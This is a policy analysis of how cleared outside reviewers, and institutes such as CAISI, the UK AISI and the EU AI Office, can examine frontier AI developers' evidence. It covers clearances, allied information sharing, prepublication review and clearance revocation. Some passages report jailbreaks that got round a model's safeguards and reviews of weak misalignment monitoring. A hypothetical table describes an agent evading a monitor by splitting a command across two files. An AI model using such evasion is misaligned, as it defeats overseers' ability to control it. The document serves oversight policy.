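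The new agreements build on older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, which covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks. CAISI said in May that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Readers cannot tell from that total how many used classified material or how thorough they were. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that later in May the Commerce Department deleted, without explanation, the part of its website describing the three new agreements.

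CAISI's official role is mainly unclassified work. Its current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, titled with the agency's new name, says it is to "lead unclassified evaluations" of national security risks and work with the intelligence agencies on methods. The NSA has the main role in the classified test under Executive Order 14409. Its deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

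Cleared staff can still be useful in unclassified work. A specialist who knows about the water company could suggest an unclassified test of how well models operate industrial pumps, and uncleared colleagues could run it. But the specialist could not tell them why the test mattered, and might have to drop the idea if the choice of test would reveal what the government knew.

### The halt to CAISI's public reports

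On June 9, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources. The officials, who included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, described the halt as a pause while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing the results within the government.

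The White House did not confirm or deny the report. Its spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. The instruction is not public, so its exact date, its wording and any exceptions are unknown.

There seem to have been exceptions, because CAISI published two assessments the following month. The first, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), is a 21-page report on a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. It found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable model of that kind at its release, and about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The report is dated July 8, and NIST (2026) released it on July 17. The second, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), came out six days later and covers another Chinese model.

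*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story from November, said that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. That is too sweeping for the whole period since June. The Kimi K3 assessment compared the Chinese model with leading American ones but did not name them, so readers could not tell which American model was the most dangerous. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives overall scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3 and an average of 76.2% for the American models. A ban on reports about American models would fit the evidence, and so would a rule that officials must approve each report.

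The halt withheld less from the public than it might seem, because CAISI had already kept most of its 40 or more evaluations private. But it came at a bad time. The Journal's story appeared on the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, three days before the government restricted the model. CAISI tested Fable's safeguards during the dispute that followed, and the public learned of its favourable verdict from Anthropic. When an agency cannot publish its results, a developer can announce only the favourable ones.

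Some of the administration's allies objected too. In a letter on June 26, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd argued that CAISI's findings helped other researchers, and that its reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid insecure models.

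### How AISI vets its staff

AISI lets many employees start with much lighter vetting. In its job adverts, it asks for the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, a check of identity, right to work, employment history and criminal record that the UK government applies to all civil servants. It also strongly prefers people who could pass a Counter-Terrorist Check, the next level up. Some posts need a higher clearance, which AISI specifies in the advert.

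Applicants for UK vetting normally need about three years' residence in the UK for a Counter-Terrorist Check, five for a Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting, though officials can make exceptions. AISI states in its job adverts that it may be able to hire people of any nationality. A Canadian who has worked in London for four years could therefore join AISI and probably pass a Counter-Terrorist Check, while a Canadian with a US green card could not apply for CAISI's research post.

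AISI protects developers' secrets with its own version of need-to-know. It divides its staff into groups with different access, lists each group's members, and uses code names for the main AI companies and for each test of an unreleased model. These rules cover unclassified commercial information, and they show that an organisation can restrict information tightly without giving everyone a high-level clearance.

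The institute has had close links with the security agencies since it began as a government taskforce in 2023, when the director of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, sat on its advisory board. It now works with the Defence Ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. It also has a joint team with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on criminal misuse of AI.

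AISI still publishes much of its work. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 models, and AISI also releases its testing software, Inspect, for free. But it does not reveal its full methods, even to the developers whose models it tests. At the time of its early account, AISI was still working out how to tell a developer about a finding that might affect national security. A developer could therefore give AISI all the information it asked for and not be told the most important result.

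### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office has stronger legal powers than either institute but less access to intelligence. It is part of the European Commission, which in August 2026 gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents from developers, evaluate their models and fine them. National security remains the responsibility of the member states, so the AI Office has no intelligence service like the NSA or GCHQ to support it.

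A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts advises the office and can warn it about dangerous models. The Commission can also appoint panel members or other independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. The AI Act requires panel members to have up-to-date expertise, be independent of AI developers and keep what they learn confidential, but it does not require them to have a security clearance.

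This was apparently deliberate, because the same law requires clearances elsewhere. If a police or migration authority develops its own high-risk AI system, only regulators' staff with the appropriate clearance may read the system's technical file. The lawmakers evidently thought clearances were needed to protect police secrets but not developers' trade secrets.

Some AI Office staff may have clearances for other reasons, such as handling classified information that a member state could send to the office. The number of staff with clearances is not public.

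### Whether government staff make cleared outsiders unnecessary

The case for relying on government staff is strongest when the evidence is classified, because they already have a sponsor, a reason to see the material and somewhere to read it. By the earlier estimate, five full-time employees could do the work of a standing pool of 32 outside reviewers, except when several reviews overlapped. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, including benefits and office space, the five would cost $1.25 million a year.

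That is a small amount for the federal government but an eighth of CAISI's budget, which ABC News puts at $10 million a year. At the same assumed cost, the whole budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The AI models used free of charge in the July investigation at OpenAI would have cost CAISI about 4% of its annual budget. AISI has about eight times as much money, so its larger output is not surprising.

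CAISI can get more done by working with companies. In October, Scale AI, which builds tests and training data, released 600 chemistry questions it had developed with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 models on them. Even when a model identified a possible harmful use for a question, it usually answered. The government chose the subject, and Scale supplied much of the labour under a cooperative research agreement.

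The partnership took 20 months to produce its first test, though. It also raises a question about Scale's independence that clearances would not resolve, because Meta, which develops its own frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025.

CAISI has also had trouble keeping its leaders. The White House removed one director in April after a few days, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months. NIST's director has also run CAISI since then, and other staff have left. A specialist with a TS/SCI clearance and skills in both hacking and AI can earn more at a contractor or a developer, so CAISI might lose the few people who understand its classified work. An outside reviewer could leave too, but a sponsor that used several organisations would be less exposed to one agency's staffing problems.

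CAISI's independence from the White House is even weaker. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, said that three senior CAISI officials would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited the two men to help manage CAISI. A White House official said the move would bring CAISI's leaders closer to decisions on AI, and some supporters hope it will bring more money. But officials who want good relations with AI companies could tone down or withhold a bad result. AISI is part of a government department, so British ministers could in principle do the same.

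A large part of the job is checking whether a company's staff followed its safety policy, reported an incident promptly or fixed a broken monitor, and neither institute normally does this. CAISI's published tasks concern what models can do and how secure they are, and do not include such checks. Outside reviewers did this kind of work in the two pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI, and testing a finished model, with or without classified questions, would not have uncovered what they found.

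The EU AI Office can go further and demand documents about a developer's conduct. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice also promise to send it their safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents. None of this requires classified information. For reviews of conduct, the realistic alternative to government staff is an outsider who has access through a contract or a legal right rather than a clearance.

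Cleared outsiders would be most useful for checking the government's own classified tests. Suppose a CAISI specialist concluded that the NSA's hacking test missed an important skill. The specialist's managers would answer to Cairncross, who reportedly helped stop CAISI's public reports. His office also sent the letter refusing to release the testing framework, according to The Information. A cleared professor with a permanent university post could criticise the test at less risk, but would still need the government's permission to see it.

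## Whether one country accepts another's clearances

Even within the US government, a reviewer may have trouble using one agency's clearance at another. Executive Order 12968 and a 2004 intelligence reform law do require agencies to accept one another's investigations and clearance decisions, a practice called reciprocity. A 2018 directive from the director of national intelligence normally gives them five working days to do so.

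The exceptions are broad. An agency can refuse to accept another agency's clearance if it has new information that casts doubt on the person, if the last investigation is more than seven years old, or if the first agency granted the clearance with a waiver, meaning that it knew of a problem and accepted the risk. It can also insist on a polygraph that the first agency did not require. Managers of special access programmes, which protect unusually sensitive secrets, can add further conditions. If the Commerce Department had cleared a professor for work at CAISI, for example, the NSA could still require a polygraph before letting the professor work on its hacking test.

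Nobody knows how often agencies follow the rule. In 2010, officials told GAO that they routinely honoured other agencies' clearances, but GAO found that agencies lacked complete records to confirm this. In January 2024, GAO reported that the data were still unreliable. It also found that agencies often lacked the information they needed about a person's earlier vetting, and that some repeated parts of other agencies' work because they didn't trust it.

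### How allies share secrets

No equivalent rule applies between countries. The US instead signs general security agreements, in which each government promises to protect the other's classified information about as carefully as its own and not to pass it to a third country without permission. The agreement with the UK dates from 1961. These agreements set the terms for sharing but do not oblige either government to share anything.

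A British visitor who needs to see classified American material relies on a security assurance, which is the British government's written confirmation that it has cleared the visitor to a stated level. The British government sends this to the US authorities with a visit request that gives the dates, place and purpose. The US authorities accept the assurance as evidence that the visitor is trustworthy, but they do not issue a US clearance, which Executive Order 12968 normally reserves for US citizens. The visitor sees the material as a representative of the UK, and only for the purpose in the request.

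The material must also be releasable to the UK. American officials mark some documents NOFORN, which forbids release to any foreign national. A British official with the highest UK clearance can't open a NOFORN file, even one at the lowest level of classification. Other documents are marked REL TO, followed by the countries that may receive them. "REL TO USA, GBR" permits release to the UK, and "REL TO USA, FVEY" to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. If a document has neither marking, an official with authority over foreign disclosure has to decide before anyone shows it to a foreigner.

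### Vetting in the UK

UK vetting has one baseline check and three main levels of clearance:

| Level | What it normally allows | Usual residence in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Personnel Security Standard (a check, not a clearance) | Work with Official material and occasional access to Secret | No fixed period |
| Counter-Terrorist Check | Work near people or places at risk of attack, or with information useful to terrorists | 3 years |
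| Security Check | Regular access to Secret, and occasional supervised access to Top Secret | 5 years |
| Developed Vetting | Regular access to Top Secret | 10 years |

The UK does not generally require clearance holders to be citizens. Residence matters because officials need a record they can check, so an Indian engineer who has lived in Manchester for six years can get a Security Check if a sponsor needs the engineer to have one. Foreign nationals cannot hold some posts, including jobs at the intelligence agencies, or see documents marked "UK Eyes Only".

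When the National Audit Office examined the UK's vetting agency in January 2023, the agency had been missing its targets, which were to finish most Counter-Terrorist Checks and Security Checks within 25 days and most Developed Vetting cases within 95. Those targets are far shorter than the average American waits of more than six months, but comparing UK targets with actual American waits makes the UK look faster than it was.

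Canada can also clear permanent residents, whereas Australia normally requires citizenship. The Indian engineer could therefore be eligible in Canada or Britain but not in Australia or the US. But a British or Canadian clearance would not necessarily let the engineer read American documents held in those countries, because the US usually has to agree before an ally shows American secrets to a citizen of a third country. AISI, which can hire people of any nationality, may therefore have cleared employees who can read a British report on a model but not an American report on the same model.

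### A British reviewer in San Francisco

Suppose a British citizen works for a London nonprofit and has a Security Check from an earlier project with AISI. A developer in San Francisco invites her to examine its evidence on whether a model could help hackers. Most of it belongs to the company, but one annex is a Secret document that compares the company's results with a government test. She would need these permissions:

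| Permission | Who gives it | What could stop her |
|---|---|---|
| To read the company's own evidence | The developer, by contract | The developer and the nonprofit fail to agree terms |
| To do the work in the US | Immigration authorities | A business visitor can attend meetings, but weeks of hands-on testing might need a work visa |
| To receive any export-controlled technology | The Commerce Department, if no exception applies | The department refuses a licence or issues an order like the one in June |
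| To release the annex to the UK | The US agency that wrote it | The agency has marked it NOFORN |
| To see it on the UK's behalf | A British government body | No British official needs her to read it |
| To rely on her UK clearance | The British government, through a security assurance | Her clearance has lapsed since the AISI project |
| To read it in a particular place | The US agency and a cleared host | The developer has no facility clearance |

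The first three permissions would let her see everything except the annex, and for that material she might need only the contract and permission to enter the country. She would need the other four as well to see the annex, and the British government's may be the hardest to get. Security agreements cover sharing between governments, but her nonprofit is reviewing the developer for the public. AISI would have to adopt that part of her work as its own, then persuade the American agency that the UK had a good reason to see the annex.

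If the annex contained nuclear weapons data, even a REL TO marking would not be enough. A 1958 agreement lets the US and UK governments exchange some of this data for their weapons programmes, but an AI evaluator is not part of those programmes.

She could start on the company's evidence as soon as she arrived, but getting permission to read the annex would probably take weeks of correspondence between governments. If she stayed six weeks, permission could arrive after she had gone home. Having a cleared American read the annex, or the agency write an unclassified summary, would usually be more practical, but she would then have to trust someone else's account of the one document she could not check. That may be tolerable for a small annex, but if the developer's main safety claim rested on the government test, she could not honestly say she had verified it.

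### Joint tests by AISI and CAISI

British and American government testers have worked together on unreleased models, mostly by avoiding this problem. In April 2024 the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding under which their AI institutes would run at least one joint test and explore exchanging staff. Britain's AI Security Institute had begun joint testing by the time it gave an early account of its work. The American institute, now CAISI, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 that gave it access to their models before and after release and anticipated close work with the British institute.

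Two joint tests before release followed:

| Model | What the institutes tested | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Biology, hacking, software development and safeguards | November 19, 2024, four weeks after release |
| OpenAI's o1 | Biology, hacking and software development | December 18, 2024, about two weeks after release |

Each institute ran its own tests and they published the results together, so a reader could see whether two teams with different methods reached similar conclusions. Both found that publicly known jailbreaks got round Claude's safeguards in most cases. In the American institute's hacking tests, o1 solved 45% of the tasks, compared with 35% for the best model the institute used for comparison.

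The memorandum and the companies' consent made these tests possible, and neither published report depended on readers or testers having matching clearances. The evidence belonged to the companies, which could show it to a British official as easily as to an American one. This evidence could be very sensitive. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers non-public versions of its systems, internal security information and data from its classifiers, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

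The cooperation has continued, at least for Chinese models. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, about three weeks after the US lifted its export controls on Anthropic's models.

### What happened to AISI in June 2026

AISI had good access to models before those controls. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes it as the only government organisation outside the US to receive Anthropic's first Mythos model for safety testing in April. AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

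AISI almost certainly lost access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 when the export-control order arrived on June 12. The order covered every foreigner regardless of country, which Mayer Brown called unprecedented. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that the British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance". On June 16 a minister told the House of Lords that both models were unavailable worldwide (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). She stressed that AISI had tested them before launch, but did not suggest it could still use them.

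The partial reprieve of June 26 applied only to staff of listed American organisations, so it would not have helped AISI's staff, who worked for a foreign government. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) lists AI safety institutes outside the US among those affected by the restrictions on foreign access.

Neither government has confirmed exactly what AISI lost. British ministers rarely discuss such details. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records one refusing in January to give a running commentary on which models were being tested. The order named only the newer models, so AISI may have kept the April version of Mythos. A private exemption for AISI is possible but unlikely, because Anthropic had disabled the models even for Americans.

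Holding a clearance did not protect access to Mythos 5. Some analysts at the NSA, where many staff hold TS/SCI clearances, also lost access, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). If American intelligence staff could lose access overnight, a British tester with Developed Vetting was unlikely to keep it.

### The second interruption

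AISI's access became uncertain again in September, without any export order. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported on September 9 that Anthropic had not submitted its latest model, Mythos 5.1, to the institute. Two weeks later it emerged that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, an unnamed official gave the reason as "Because they're American companies" and said the policy applied to every new frontier model.

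Despite the policy, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that same month, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Perhaps US testers had already finished with that model, or perhaps OpenAI had not yet received the request.

The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the White House had dropped its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, which matches the time between the two press reports. For Mythos 5.1, the interruption lasted at least 32 days, counting from Ruberry's article. A delay that long can defeat the purpose of pre-release testing, because the developer may have already settled the safeguards that AISI would have tried to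 improve.

The US government had a legitimate reason to test first. If a new model could break into American networks, officials would want to fix the weaknesses before more people had access to the model. But they could have asked AISI to test at the same time under strict conditions, and the British would have had little reason to leak a weakness that probably threatened their own networks too.

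AISI has no legal power to demand a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, so it had no way to resist. A paper from the University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of using commercial contracts. This would give the UK stronger grounds to complain. But the 2024 memorandum was already an agreement between governments, and it prevented neither interruption. A new agreement would need to bind the US government not to obstruct testing and set out what happens when the US believes its own security is at risk.

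### Experts from the EU, Japan, Korea and India

Other foreign experts could in principle follow the same route as the British reviewer. The US has had security agreements with Korea since 1987, India since 2002, and both Japan and the EU's institutions since 2007. It also has separate agreements with many EU countries. In practice, experts from these places could read fewer documents than the British reviewer, because they may not read files marked for the Five Eyes. The agreements with the three Asian countries were written mainly for military information, so a classified AI test might need further arrangements.

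Finding a sponsor at home is another obstacle. An EU expert would rely on a clearance from their own country. Japan had very few cleared people outside government until May 2025, when a law took effect that extended vetting to companies handling sensitive economic and technological information. An engineer at a Japanese AI company now has a plausible way to get cleared, but an independent academic still needs the government to want to share information with them.

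Access to unclassified models has also been uneven. According to Chatham House, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, but the EU lost it within days because of the export controls. In September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5, but not Mythos 5.1. Unlike AISI, the EU AI Office has legal powers over models sold in Europe, but these would not make a classified American annex releasable.

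For most of these experts, unclassified cooperation is the realistic option. Japan, Korea and the EU, along with the UK and the US, founded an international network of AI institutes with other members in 2024, but India was not a founding member. The UK also said in April 2026 that it would work on AI security with France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). These partners can share test methods without clearing anyone, but they cannot give one another access to an American company's unreleased model.

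Developers could make that access depend less on nationality. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) proposes matching security measures to what an evaluator can access. Someone who can inspect a model's internal workings poses a greater risk of theft than someone who only sends it questions, and so should face tighter controls, such as access that expires and covers only what the test requires. The proposal, from a project Google supported, covers private evaluators rather than governments. A developer could apply the same controls to a reviewer from Seoul, Bangalore or Boston, unless an export order prevented it.

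## What a cleared reviewer may publish

A cleared reviewer accepts limits on what they can publish, and those limits normally last for life. Everyone with access to classified information signs Standard Form 312, the government's general nondisclosure agreement. People who receive sensitive compartmented information (SCI) also sign Form 4414, which requires them to show certain writings to the government before publishing them.

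| | General agreement (Standard Form 312) | SCI agreement (Form 4414) |
|---|---|---|
| What the signer promises | Not to give classified information to anyone unauthorised | The same for SCI |
| Duty before publishing | To ask an official if unsure whether something is classified | To submit any writing that contains SCI, may derive from it or describes activities related to it |
| How long it binds | For life, unless the government releases the signer in writing | The same |

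Under the general agreement, a reviewer with only a Secret clearance could therefore publish without permission, but would risk misjudging what is classified. Other rules may also apply. The contractors' manual forbids a company to publish even unclassified information about a classified contract without the review the contract specifies. If METR took such a contract to compare a developer's results with the NSA's, it might need approval just to describe the project.

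### Prepublication review

In prepublication review, an author sends a draft to the agency that gave them access. That agency consults any other agency whose secrets might be involved and marks what must be removed. Each agency sets its own rules for what authors must submit. The CIA asks its former staff to submit anything they write about intelligence, or about any subject on which they had access to classified information, even if they are sure it contains no secrets. The nondisclosure agreement for sensitive compartmented information (SCI) also covers fiction.

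Suppose a METR researcher spends six weeks working with SCI on the NSA's hacking test and then returns to METR. Ten years later, a paper she writes on AI and hacking might still need review if it touched on what she learned during the test. She also could not show the draft to uncleared co-authors until the agency approved it, which would be a serious handicap in a field where people write in teams.

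In the SCI agreement, the government promises an answer within 30 working days, or about six weeks, which is longer than OpenAI took to replace GPT-5.1. Books can take much longer. The Pentagon took about eight months to review a book on interrogation by Mark Fallon, a former counterterrorism investigator, and then demanded 113 redactions.

An author who disagrees can appeal within the agency and then sue. In *McGehee v. Casey* (1983), a federal appeals court held that judges must check that the agency has good reasons for its deletions, but should defer to its judgment about harm. The CIA first wanted 339 deletions from a 1974 book co-written by Victor Marchetti, one of its former officers, but reduced that to 168 after negotiation and litigation. The publisher printed blank spaces in place of the deleted text so readers could see how much was missing.

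Officials can also use the process to delay a book they dislike. In December 2019, John Bolton, a former national security adviser, submitted for review a memoir critical of President Trump. The career official in charge concluded in April that it contained no classified information, but the White House began a second review under a political appointee. The government then sued to stop the book but failed because copies were already circulating, and it dropped the rest of its case in 2021. An AI reviewer whose findings embarrassed the White House could face the same treatment with far less money for lawyers.

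### What the courts have decided

The leading case is *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had signed an agreement to submit his writing for review before publication, but he published a book about the fall of Saigon without doing so. The government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book revealed nothing classified, but the Supreme Court still held that Snepp had breached a position of trust and gave the government all his profits. A reviewer who skipped a required review could therefore lose in court even if the publication contained nothing classified.

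In *Edgar v. Haines* (2021), five former officials, including Fallon, argued that four agencies' rules were too vague and gave censors too much discretion. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let them bring the case but rejected both arguments. It treated *Snepp* as the governing precedent and found the rules a reasonable way to protect secrets. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2022, which left the ruling in place.

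The Fourth Circuit held in an earlier case about Marchetti that the government may not use these agreements to suppress unclassified information. But the CIA's rules also let it stop current staff and contractors from publishing material that would interfere with the agency's work. A reviewer of AI safety evidence would be less free to publish while working for an agency with such a rule than after leaving.

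### Criminal law and protected reports

Disclosing classified information can be a crime under several US laws, though no single law covers all of it. Prosecutors mostly use the Espionage Act of 1917, under which wilfully giving national defence information to someone not entitled to it carries up to 10 years in prison for each offence. A separate law covers codes and communications intelligence, which might include some of the material behind an NSA test. For Restricted Data, the maximum sentence is life if the person meant to harm the US or help another country.

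Judges have generally not let defendants argue that a leak served the public. Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, received a sentence of five years and three months in 2018 for sending one classified report about Russian election hacking to a news website. British law is similar. The House of Lords ruled in 2002 that a former intelligence officer charged under the Official Secrets Act 1989 could not plead the public interest. The Act applies to government contractors as well as officials, though its maximum sentence was set at two years.

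A cleared reviewer who finds danger or wrongdoing can report it to an agency's inspector general (its internal watchdog) or to members of Congress entitled to receive the information. The general agreement preserves the right to make such reports, including reports of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Under a 1998 law, intelligence agency contractors can also take an "urgent concern" to Congress through an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible.

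These channels would fit some AI cases poorly. The 1998 law excludes differences of opinion about public policy, and an official could try to describe a complaint about the quality of the NSA's test as one. Even a successful report goes to people who must keep it secret. Inspectors general oversee agencies, not AI companies. If a reviewer learned from a developer's records that it was hiding a danger, their options would depend largely on their contract. Charnock and colleagues recommend that such contracts let reviewers take serious concerns to the developer's board, and to a government body if that fails.

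### What METR published about Anthropic

METR has published severe criticism based on private evidence without government review. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend), partly because monitoring and other safeguards would limit the harm. METR's staff received an internal version that included material missing from the public one.

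Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do great harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

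Anthropic could have redacted any part of this review or vetoed it, but it made no redactions. The reviewers changed some wording and a method after its comments but kept all their conclusions. This shows that a company can tolerate an unfavorable verdict, though the contract did not require it to, and the reviewers knew about the veto while writing.

METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May. It agreed with Anthropic that an earlier model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the company's evidence inadequate. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". In March, METR (2026) had seen an unredacted Anthropic report on sabotage and judged the company's redactions against four criteria. For an author in prepublication review, the only comparable outside check is a judge.

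Anthropic used its powers much more heavily in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff conducted about fifteen interviews and studied internal data over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

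METR could state this conclusion freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Three weeks earlier, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had described an arrangement in which evaluators see what the company will not publish, and share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

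The November terms let METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The same terms applied to a companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

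On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report, which METR could not give to Members of Parliament. On December 4, White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by December 11.

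### Three sentences from an imagined review

Suppose a reviewer has tested a developer's monitoring and wants to publish three sentences. The second column is based on the kind of narrow redaction right that Charnock and colleagues recommend. Under it, the developer may remove sensitive details but not unfavourable findings, and the reviewer reports whether any redaction matters to the conclusions.

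| Sentence | Developer's narrow redaction right | Prepublication review |
|---|---|---|
| "The monitoring is too weak to support the claim that risk is low." | It stays. Under a full veto, like Anthropic's in October, the developer could remove it. | It stays if it rests on the developer's evidence. The agency can delete it if it would reveal the result of a classified test. |
| "The monitor missed 38 of 100 planted attempts at sabotage." | The developer might remove the figure if it would help attackers. The reviewer could propose "more than a third". | It stays if the developer ran the test. The agency would probably delete it if it came from a classified test. |
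| "An agent can avoid the monitor by splitting a command between two files." | The developer would probably remove it, at least until it had fixed the flaw. | It stays if the reviewer found the flaw in the developer's unclassified records. If a government team found it and classified the finding, the agency can delete it, even after a fix. |

Prepublication review would do little to protect the developer. An agency looking for classified information has no general duty to remove a company's trade secrets, and it might approve a sentence describing a flaw that attackers could still use. The developer would want its own right to redact, so a reviewer who used both classified and proprietary evidence would need two approvals, and each side could delete a different part of the argument.

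A reviewer who published the figure of 38 against the developer's wishes could be sued and lose future access. If the figure were classified, the reviewer could go to prison.

### When an unclassified summary is enough

Defenders of clearances can reply that cleared bodies regularly publish useful work. JASON has released unclassified reports for decades, and the Government Accountability Office often issues public versions of classified audits. Agencies can declassify a conclusion while protecting its sources. A reviewer can also write the public version first and put the classified details in an annex.

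A summary can be enough when the safety claim depends on a simple result. If a developer claimed that its model was worse at hacking than an existing public model, readers would need to know roughly what the test measured, how both models scored and whether the testers had full access. They would not need to see the questions, but they would have to trust the testers, so it would help if the testers were independent of both the developer and the agency that wrote the test. Readers would learn much less from a statement that a model fell below the NSA's threshold, because the government has not published its framework.

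Claims that depend on judgment need more explanation. METR reported in November that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different estimate. Readers who see only the estimate cannot tell how likely that is.

A summary can also mislead by leaving out the reasons. A one-line summary of METR's October review would have looked like an endorsement of Anthropic's report, but the reviewers based their conclusion mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and the next model may not have the same limits.

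## How a government can withdraw a clearance from a reviewer

A reviewer who publishes an unwelcome finding may worry about losing the clearance the work required. The US government can end someone's access to classified information in four ways, two of which require no explanation.

| Action | What the government decides | Notice and appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension | To stop access while it looks into a concern | The person learns of the suspension but normally cannot appeal unless the agency goes on to propose revocation |
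| Revocation | That the person is no longer eligible | Written reasons, a chance to reply and an appeal |
| Denial of need-to-know | That the person does not require particular information | None |
| End of sponsorship | That no current job requires the person to have a clearance | None, though a new sponsor can usually reactivate the clearance within two years |

Revocation gives the reviewer the most protection. Under Executive Order 12968, the agency must explain its reasons in as much detail as national security allows. The reviewer can hire a lawyer, ask for the documents behind the decision, reply in writing and appear before an official. They can then appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. The agency's head can withhold any of these steps by personally certifying that providing it would damage national security.

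Contractors' employees can also get a hearing before an administrative judge. This process resulted from *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), in which an engineer had lost his clearance and his career because of statements by people he could not question. The Supreme Court held that neither Congress nor the president had authorised a procedure that denied him that chance, and President Eisenhower created a fairer one the next year.

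If an employer drops its sponsorship of a contractor whose clearance is suspended, Pentagon officials normally close the case without a decision. The contractor then cannot clear their name and has to disclose the suspension on any later application.

An agency could cut off a critic's access to evidence without revoking the critic's clearance. If a professor concluded that the NSA's hacking test was badly designed, the NSA could decide that the professor no longer needed to see the results. The professor would still have a valid clearance, but would have no accusation to contest and no way to regain access.

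### *Egan* and what courts still review

The main limit on court review comes from *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan lost his job at a submarine base after the Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal record. He appealed to the board that hears federal employees' cases, and the question was whether the board could decide if the Navy was right to deny the clearance.

The Supreme Court held that the board could not review the merits of the Navy's decision about Egan's clearance. The court reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that granting one means predicting whether a person might compromise secrets. An outside body without security expertise cannot sensibly second-guess that prediction, in the court's view. The board could still check whether Egan's job required a clearance and whether the Navy had followed the proper procedure. FEDweek's *Federal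 Manager's Daily Report* lists the minimum steps as notice of the reasons, access to the evidence, a chance to respond, a written decision and an appeal.

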